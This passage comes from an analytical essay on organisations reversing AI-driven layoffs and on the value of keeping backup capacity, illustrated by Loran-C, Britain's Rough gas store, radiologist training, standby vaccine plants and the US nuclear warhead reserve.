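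Ford said in June 2026 that it had "hired or promoted" 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations. Some of the 350 were already at Ford, and the others had not necessarily worked there before, so headlines about rehiring can give the false impression that Ford brought back 350 engineers it had dismissed. Ford still uses the AI, and credits its quality gains to both the AI and its engineers.

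Nobody knows how common such reversals are, though several businesses have published figures. Tilo (2026), in *AI rebounding will cost more*, collects the main ones:

| Business | What it sells | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| SHL | Tests of job applicants and employees | 51% of workers replaced by AI would want a substantial pay rise before going back |
| Careerminds | Help for employers that are laying people off | Of organisations that made AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had rehired for 25–50% of the roles and 35.6% for more than half |
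| Gartner | Research and advice for managers | Employers will rehire 30% of the workers AI replaces by 2029 (a forecast) |

The SHL survey, published in October 2026, polled more than 2,000 adults in the US and Britain. It asked people what they would want, so it doesn't measure how often employers rehire. The 51% also applies only to those who had lost a job to AI, presumably a small part of the sample. If that group had 100 people, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, even with random sampling.

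The figures from Careerminds and Gartner are hard to reconcile. By Careerminds' figures, the average organisation had already rehired for at least 26% of the roles it cut, or about 43% if each organisation was at the midpoint of its range. Gartner expects only 30% by 2029. Large companies might rehire less than small ones, which would explain some of the gap, but planners shouldn't treat either number as an established rate.

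All three businesses also gain when employers worry about having cut the wrong people. An SHL executive blames the problem on companies having no reliable measure of what their workers can do, which SHL's tests are meant to provide. Gartner published its forecast alongside a planning method for avoiding the mistake. The staffing company Robert Half, which Bussewitz cites on managers refilling jobs they had cut because of AI, earns money when companies hire. The findings could still be right, but a ministry should give them less weight than payroll records, which would show who came back.

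The same figures suggest that many replacements have lasted. Just under a third of the organisations in the Careerminds study did not report rehiring for even a quarter of the roles they had cut. If Gartner is right, 70% of the workers whom AI replaces will not have been rehired by 2029. US employers have cited AI for more than 120,000 job cuts in 2026, about 21% of the cuts that the outplacement company Challenger, Gray & Christmas has counted. Some of these employers cut jobs to free up money to spend on AI, so even a permanent cut doesn't always mean that AI took over the work.

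Successful replacements are probably less visible than failures, because a company whose chatbot works well has no reversal to announce. But SHL's Lucy Beaumont says companies don't always publicise their reversals, since shareholders may have liked the original cuts. The first bias makes failures look more common than they are and the second makes them look less common, and nobody has measured either.

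### Why a company can often rehire when a state can't

Klarna could decide to recruit customer service agents and pay them from its own revenue. The weather service needed permission to hire during a federal hiring freeze, had to follow civil service rules and depended on Congress for its budget. Even if its managers had recognised the mistake on the first day, they could still have waited months to advertise the jobs.

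A company can also hire people whom other companies have trained, so one that dismisses its whole customer service team can still find skilled agents. Government, however, often trains most of the people who do a particular job, such as testing nuclear weapons or issuing tornado warnings. Some of them do keep working in their field after they leave. Rick Spinrad, who ran NOAA under President Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that private weather companies now employ many of the most capable meteorologists the government fired. The government might buy forecasts from these companies or rehire some of the meteorologists, though it would have to compete with private pay. Spinrad also worries about what would happen if the only supplier of a service lost its funding.

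Customers give a company faster warning, too. If a chatbot annoys them, they complain or leave, and managers can see the effect in the next quarter's sales. A family in Kansas can't take its money elsewhere when tornado warnings get worse, and people may mistake bad forecasts for bad luck for years. Klarna's customers can also use another payment company while it recruits, but no other government will launch the missing weather balloons.

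The contrast isn't absolute. An engineer who knows why a Ford part keeps failing may be as hard to replace as a senior forecaster, and a company that waits too long to rehire can go bankrupt. Ford still had engineers it could promote, so it had kept something like a reserve core, whether or not it meant to. Much of the federal government has one too, since most agencies shrank rather than closed.

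The US Agency for International Development (USAID) is in a worse position, because a future administration couldn't restore it simply by promoting the people who stayed. USAID and the Education Department had the steepest job cuts of any major agencies, according to Pew Research Center (2026), and in July 2025 the government shut USAID down and moved its remaining operations into the State Department.

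## What happened to earlier backup systems

Less than two years have passed since federal agencies lost staff in 2025, and the results of some decisions take decades to become clear. This section therefore looks at older decisions. The US switched off a radio navigation network because satellites did the job better, and Britain let its largest gas store close because it could import gas instead. Hospitals kept training radiologists after a leading AI researcher told them to stop. The US government also paid for standby vaccine plants, and it has kept spare nuclear warheads since the end of the Cold War.

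### Loran-C, switched off in 2010

Loran-C was a network of ground stations whose radio signals let ships and aircraft work out their position. By 2009 most navigators relied on GPS satellites, and Barack Obama declared Loran-C obsolete that May, according to the official history *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*. Congress debated upgrading the stations to a more precise version, eLoran, as a national backup for GPS, but in October it let the government close them.

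The U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) sets out two conditions for closing the Loran-C network. The Coast Guard had to certify that ships would be just as safe, and the Department of Homeland Security had to certify that the country didn't need the network as a backup for GPS. Both did so, and the shutdown began in February 2010. But as Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup* points out, the same notice said the government had not yet decided whether GPS needed a backup, so officials gave up Loran-C before they knew how valuable it would be as one.

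Closing Loran was meant to save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years, according to Inside GNSS's *FY 2010 Budget Outline Proposes to End Loran*. The government had already spent $160 million over ten years partly modernising the stations. It could not recover that money, but the work had reduced the cost of finishing the upgrade.

In 2006 an independent team led by Bradford Parkinson, one of the main designers of GPS, had unanimously recommended finishing eLoran and keeping it. GPS and Loran were unlikely to fail together, because GPS satellites run on solar panels in space and Loran transmitters ran on mains power inside the US. The Coast Guard replied, in a statement carried by Maritime Professional's *CG to Terminate t Loran-C*, that Loran-C wasn't designed as a backup for GPS, and that the government could study possible backups without keeping Loran-C on the air. The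 first point is fair, because a Loran signal helped only people who owned a Loran receiver, and most GPS users didn't.

According to an eLoran advocate writing in Professional Mariner, a 2009 report for two federal departments found that the benefits of keeping eLoran would be 13 times the cost if GPS suffered one high-impact outage in 15 years. On that figure, eLoran was worth keeping if the chance of such an outage was above 1 in 13 over the 15 years, or about 0.5% a year.

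GPS has had no long nationwide outage since the closure, although interference disrupted flights around Denver and Dallas in 2022. This record is weak evidence that the closure was right. If the true risk of such an outage were 2% a year, eLoran would have returned more than three times its cost on average, but there would still have been a 72% chance of no such outage in the 16 years since 2010.

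A House committee reopened the question of a GPS backup in 2014, and a 2018 law required the Transportation Department to set up a ground-based backup for GPS timing if Congress provided the money. In December 2022 GAO found that the department still had no finished strategic plan for coping with GPS disruption. The department has since awarded five contracts, worth almost $5 million in total, for services that could complement GPS. RNT Foundation's *5 DOT Awards for CPNT Show Continued Engagement, But Challenges Remain* (2025) complains that the White House budget office allows the department only to "admire the problem". The foundation campaigns for such backups, but the official record also shows slow progress. The Volpe Center, the department's research centre, finished testing a first group of technologies in June 2025 and delivered its report on the tests in March 2026, sixteen years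 after the shutdown.

If the government had kept Loran-C, it would have spent about $580 million by now at the 2010 rate and probably gained little from it. But it would also have working transmitters as jamming becomes more common. China, Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia still have Loran systems, according to RNT Foundation's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users*, and Western interest is reviving. Closing the network saved money, but by figures the government itself commissioned, it was a good decision only if officials were very confident in GPS, and they hadn't done the work that could have justified that confidence.

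### Rough, closed in 2017 and nearly empty again

Rough is an old gas field under the North Sea, 18 miles off Yorkshire. From 1985 its owners pumped gas into it in summer, when gas was cheap, and took it out in winter. It could meet about 10% of Britain's gas demand on a peak day, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Rough gas storage undertakings review* (2017). Two years of tests showed that the ageing wells might fail unpredictably, and in June 2017 its owner, the energy company Centrica, stopped using it for storage. Centrica said that storing gas there safely would require drilling new wells and rebuilding much of the site, which wouldn't be profitable.

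Ministers later described the closure of the Rough gas store as Centrica's commercial decision and not theirs, in an answer recorded by Parallel Parliament. In *Gas Security of Supply* (2017), the UK government predicted that imports and the market would be enough in "all but the most extreme cases" for the next two decades. Britain's gas sources could together deliver 130 million cubic metres a day more than the 472 million needed at the highest daily demand expected once in 20 years. The government also pointed to 2006, when a fire stopped withdrawals from Rough between February and June. Prices rose, but other stores and the pipelines from Europe supplied more gas, and nobody was cut off.

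The example of 2006 was less reassuring than it looked, because when Britain lost one store, its neighbours had gas to sell. In a continent-wide shortage, those neighbours would be bidding for the same cargoes, so imports would protect Britain less well than storage.

The Rough gas storage facility cost taxpayers nothing in a normal year. Its income came from the gap between summer and winter prices, so it earned little in mild winters and a lot in a crisis. Centrica reopened it in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up gas prices. It then held about 30 billion cubic feet, less than a third of its old capacity, and engineering work raised this to 54 billion in 2023, or about six days of average use, according to *Centrica increases Rough gas storage facility*. Centrica's storage business made £251 million in the first half of 2023 but only £53 million in the first half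 of 2024, S&P Global (2024) reports. Rough lost £45 million in 2025, according to Particle News' *Centrica profit halves as warm weather and trading slump bite*.

The reopening was possible partly by accident. Centrica had kept extracting the field's remaining gas after 2017, so the platform still had power, pipes and a crew. In effect, sales of that gas paid to keep a closed facility in repair. Centrica also reopened Rough without first carrying out the £2 billion rebuild. Its earlier claim that the site needed new wells therefore looks too strong, at least for a smaller store run more gently. This is a reason for governments to get a second opinion when an owner says that a backup can't be saved.

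That accidental fallback is now running out. Centrica (2026) told investors in July that it had put no gas into Rough over the summer and that the field would be nearly exhausted by winter, producing less than 2% of what a rebuilt store could deliver. Rough makes up half of Britain's storage capacity. Centrica has permission to operate it until 30 April 2027 (North Sea Transition Authority, *Rough consent granted*) and doesn't intend to ask for more time. In *Lack of gas storage puts UK's energy security at risk* (2026), Centrica calls storage "an insurance policy" and offers to invest the £2 billion if the government supports its income. In late November, Centrica's chief executive told staff that the government had declined a short-term deal for this winter and would give its full answer on gas storage next year, according to EconoTimes' *Centrica Says Hundreds of Jobs at Rough Could Be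 at Risk* (2026).

The bet has held so far on the supply of gas. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Gas System in Transition* (2026) maintains that the system has always met the country's needs. Shehadi's *UK power supply forecasts warn of 'tight winter days' as costs soar* (2026) reports that network operators expect enough gas this winter too, although prices have risen by about 180% since the US-Iran war began. The two decades of security look less certain. The department now cites official analysis that finds risks from 2030 if an important part of the system fails during a very cold winter. Most respondents to its consultation thought the market wouldn't keep spare capacity for such rare events, because it earns nothing in the years between.

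If Rough had stayed open at full size, it would have softened the price crisis of 2021 and 2022 without preventing it. The store could hold about 32 terawatt-hours, roughly 3.5% of a year's gas. A full store would have gained about £320 million in value for every £10 rise in the price of a megawatt-hour between summer and winter. That is a lot for one facility but very little compared with the tens of billions that the government spent helping people with their energy bills. Some of the gain would have gone to the traders who owned the gas.

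There may also be cheaper insurance. *Running on empty* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) describes how the regulator, Ofgem, chose this autumn to pay to keep open the import capacity of a pipeline from Belgium. This costs about £147 million over five years and could save up to £5.5 billion if the country lost its largest source of gas. On those figures, the deal pays for itself if the chance of such a loss over the five years is above about 3%. But the pipeline helps only if Belgium is willing to sell gas. A strategic reserve would not depend on that, but the department expects one to cost billions over 25 years.

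### Radiologists, whom hospitals went on training

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hospitals kept training radiologists after Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that they should stop. Training a radiologist in the US takes about five years after medical school, and roughly 1,000 people start each year, so there are some 5,000 trainees at a time. If each costs $150,000 a year, which is an order-of-magnitude guess, the total is about $750 million a year. Much of that pays for current medical work rather than insurance, because trainees read scans and look after patients while they learn.

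Hinton's first deadline passed in 2021 without AI replacing radiologists, and demand for them rose. In 2025 US radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places, and average pay was nearly 50% higher than in 2015. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists estimated in its 2024 census that the country had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

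He has a good case on the reading of images. By 2025, US regulators had cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening published that year, radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, guide needles into tumours, and debate unclear findings with surgeons. Cheaper reading can also lead doctors to order more scans.

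If US hospitals had taken the advice and stopped taking radiology trainees from 2017, the first missing class would have been due to finish in 2022. By now the country would be short about 5,000 radiologists, perhaps one in eight of the profession. Waiting lists would have grown, and hospitals would have had a strong incentive to use AI before testing it properly. Faster adoption might have brought some benefit, since adoption has been slow, but it is unlikely to have made up for the missing doctors.

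This doesn't settle what hospitals should do today. His longer deadline of ten years passed only last month, and AI is improving much faster than it was in 2016. Someone who starts training in 2027 will finish in 2032, and most of the forecasts described earlier give AI a good chance of matching experts at this kind of work by then. A hospital could now reasonably train fewer people to read routine screening scans and more to do procedures. If that is a mistake, the hospital will find out about five years too late, so it would do better to reduce the number of scan readers gradually.

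### Standby vaccine plants

During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, much of the vaccine reached Americans only after the worst wave had passed. The US government responded in 2012 by signing contracts for three standby manufacturing centres. It assumed that companies could do other work in ordinary years and switch to making pandemic vaccine within months.

The government initially committed about $400 million to the three centres. About $163 million of this was for Emergent BioSolutions, whose Bayview plant in Baltimore was supposed to be able to make 50 million doses of flu vaccine in four months. Spread over the eight years before Covid-19, Emergent's share was about $20 million a year. That is cheap for a vaccine factory, but few orders came in between emergencies, and Bayview had little experience of large-scale manufacturing.

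When Covid-19 arrived, the government reserved capacity at Emergent's Bayview plant in a $628 million deal. In June 2020 an expert working for the government warned officials that the plant had too few trained staff and weak quality control. The plant nevertheless began making the active ingredients for two vaccines, from Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, in the same building. In March 2021 the companies disclosed that material from the AstraZeneca vaccine had contaminated enough Johnson & Johnson ingredient for up to 15 million doses. Inspectors found peeling paint and poorly trained workers, and production stopped for months. Congressional investigators concluded in 2022 that the plant's failures had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses. The government ended the contract in late 2021, and Emergent announced in 2024 that it would close Bayview.

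Americans would probably have been vaccinated at about the same speed without Bayview, because most of their doses came from Pfizer and Moderna, which didn't use the plant. People in other countries may have been worse off than if there had been no backup at all. Without a government-backed plant standing ready, Johnson & Johnson might have looked harder for another manufacturer, and some of the extra doses might have reached countries that had hardly any.

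The idea of standby plants is not to blame for all this. Another of the centres, at Holly Springs in North Carolina, makes seasonal flu vaccine every year, which gives its staff regular full-scale rehearsals. It has since produced bird flu vaccine for the national stockpile. Holly Springs had an easier job than Bayview because the 2012 contracts were written with flu in mind. But Bayview's failures were in training and hygiene, and regular production would have exposed them long before 2021.

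### The nuclear hedge

When the Cold War ended, the US stopped testing nuclear weapons and removed thousands of warheads from its missiles and bombers. The last test took place in September 1992. The US was betting that relations with Russia would stay good enough for smaller forces and that computer models and laboratory experiments could show whether old warheads still worked.

In its 1994 review of nuclear policy, the Clinton administration kept many withdrawn warheads in reserve so that the US could redeploy them if Russia turned hostile or one type of warhead proved faulty. It also told the weapons laboratories to stay ready to resume testing within two to three years. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that favours smaller arsenals, estimated in 2025 that the US had about 1,770 deployed warheads and 1,930 in reserve.

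The government doesn't publish a separate cost for the hedge. It spends about $19 billion a year on maintaining and producing warheads, but that figure covers both deployed and hedge warheads, and the laboratories and factories that both need. Readiness to test has cost far less. The Bush administration asked for about $25 million in its 2004 budget to cut the notice needed for a test to 18 months.

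The laboratories have assessed the warheads every year since the mid-1990s and have never concluded that they need a nuclear test. The bet on computers has therefore worked so far, although designers disagree about how long that will last. The bet on Russia looks worse, because the last treaty limiting the two countries' deployed warheads expired in February 2026, leaving the US legally free to put reserve warheads back on its missiles. In October 2025 Donald Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to resume, but his energy secretary later said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

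Critics of the reserve argue that it is much larger than any likely fault would require, and that Russian planners have to treat every stored warhead as one that could return to service. Each side's hedge then gives the other a reason to keep its own. Critics of test readiness make a similar complaint, since the US would gain less from new tests than countries that have done fewer. These objections are serious, but they don't apply to keeping a weather service, a court or a spare interpreter, because other countries don't feel threatened by those.

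The best argument for the reserve is that the US lost most of its ability to make new warheads. The factory that produced their plutonium cores stopped work in 1989. Los Alamos made about 30 cores between 2007 and 2011, and completed the first of a new series for the stockpile only in 2024. Even at the official goal of 80 a year, which the government will not reach by its 2030 target, replacing 1,930 cores would take 24 years. In its 2010 review, the Obama administration expected the reserve to shrink once the factories had recovered. So the size of the reserve depends largely on how long rebuilding would take, and spending on factories could save money on warheads.

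If the US had dismantled its reserve nuclear warheads in the 1990s, it would probably be no less safe today, because it has never needed them. It could have kept their plutonium cores, as it already does with thousands from retired weapons. Giving up the ability to conduct nuclear tests might have mattered even less. The US may also be less able to test than official plans suggest, because much of the practical knowledge has been lost, as happened with the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material used in warheads.

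### The five compared

| Case | Rebuild time | Carrying cost | Use between emergencies | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loran-C | Years, and no national replacement after 16 | About $36 million a year | A shrinking number of ships and aircraft | The Coast Guard's budget |
| Rough | Months for part of it while the platform was in use, years for a full rebuild | Nothing in good years, a £45 million loss in 2025 | Every winter | The owner, from seasonal price gaps |
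| Radiologist training | About five years after medical school | Perhaps $750 million a year before counting the trainees' work | Every day | Hospitals and taxpayers |
| Emergent's vaccine plant | Years to build, equip and license | About $20 million a year before 2020 | Very little | Taxpayers |
| Nuclear hedge | Two to three years for a full test, decades for warheads | An unpublished part of $19 billion a year | Spare warheads and parts | Taxpayers |

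A backup seems to be in most danger when the organisation that pays for it would not be the one to suffer without it. The Coast Guard paid for Loran-C, but in an emergency the main benefits would have gone to airlines, telephone companies and banks. Centrica paid for a gas store that, when full, protected every gas customer, including those of its competitors. The nuclear hedge has lasted for more than thirty years, and the people who run the arsenal and ask Congress for its budget also want the reserve. Cost explains little about which backups survived, since Loran-C was among the cheapest and was the first to close.

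Regular use seems to matter even more to whether the backup works. Trainee radiologists and the Holly Springs plant do the real job all the time, while Bayview was mostly idle. But regular use also makes a backup depend on the market it serves. Rough operated every winter for three decades but closed when its winter income no longer covered the cost of new wells.

These five cases were chosen for their interest, so they can't show how often a pattern holds. Comparing them can suggest what to look for, but they differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. Vaccine plants, for example, need sterile rooms, unlike gas stores.

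### The backups that nobody missed

People mostly write about closures that went wrong. Loran-C and Rough are well documented partly because a foundation wants Loran-C back and an energy company wants Rough back, and both have funded much of the argument for restoring them. When a government drops a backup and never needs it, there is no hearing or audit, and usually nobody has a reason to look into it.

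Omega, for example, was a worldwide radio navigation system with eight transmitters, which the US ran with six partner countries. They switched it off in September 1997 because ships and aircraft had moved to GPS. The reasoning was nearly the same as for closing Loran-C, and hardly anyone outside the history of navigation remembers the decision. Omega was less accurate than Loran-C, so it was less useful as a backup. Loran-C was also still running, and closing one of two fallbacks is much less risky than closing the last one. A government would therefore be wrong to judge the second closure by how little trouble the first one caused.

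Backups that prevent trouble leave little trace, so a finance ministry can't use the famous failures to estimate what share of its cuts it will regret.

With its 2010 budget, the White House published a list of programmes it proposed to end or shrink, including Loran-C. Officials drew up the list before anyone knew how the cuts would turn out. A researcher could follow every entry to find out how many programmes the government later tried to restore, how long that took and what it cost. Sixteen years have passed, which is long enough to answer most of these questions.
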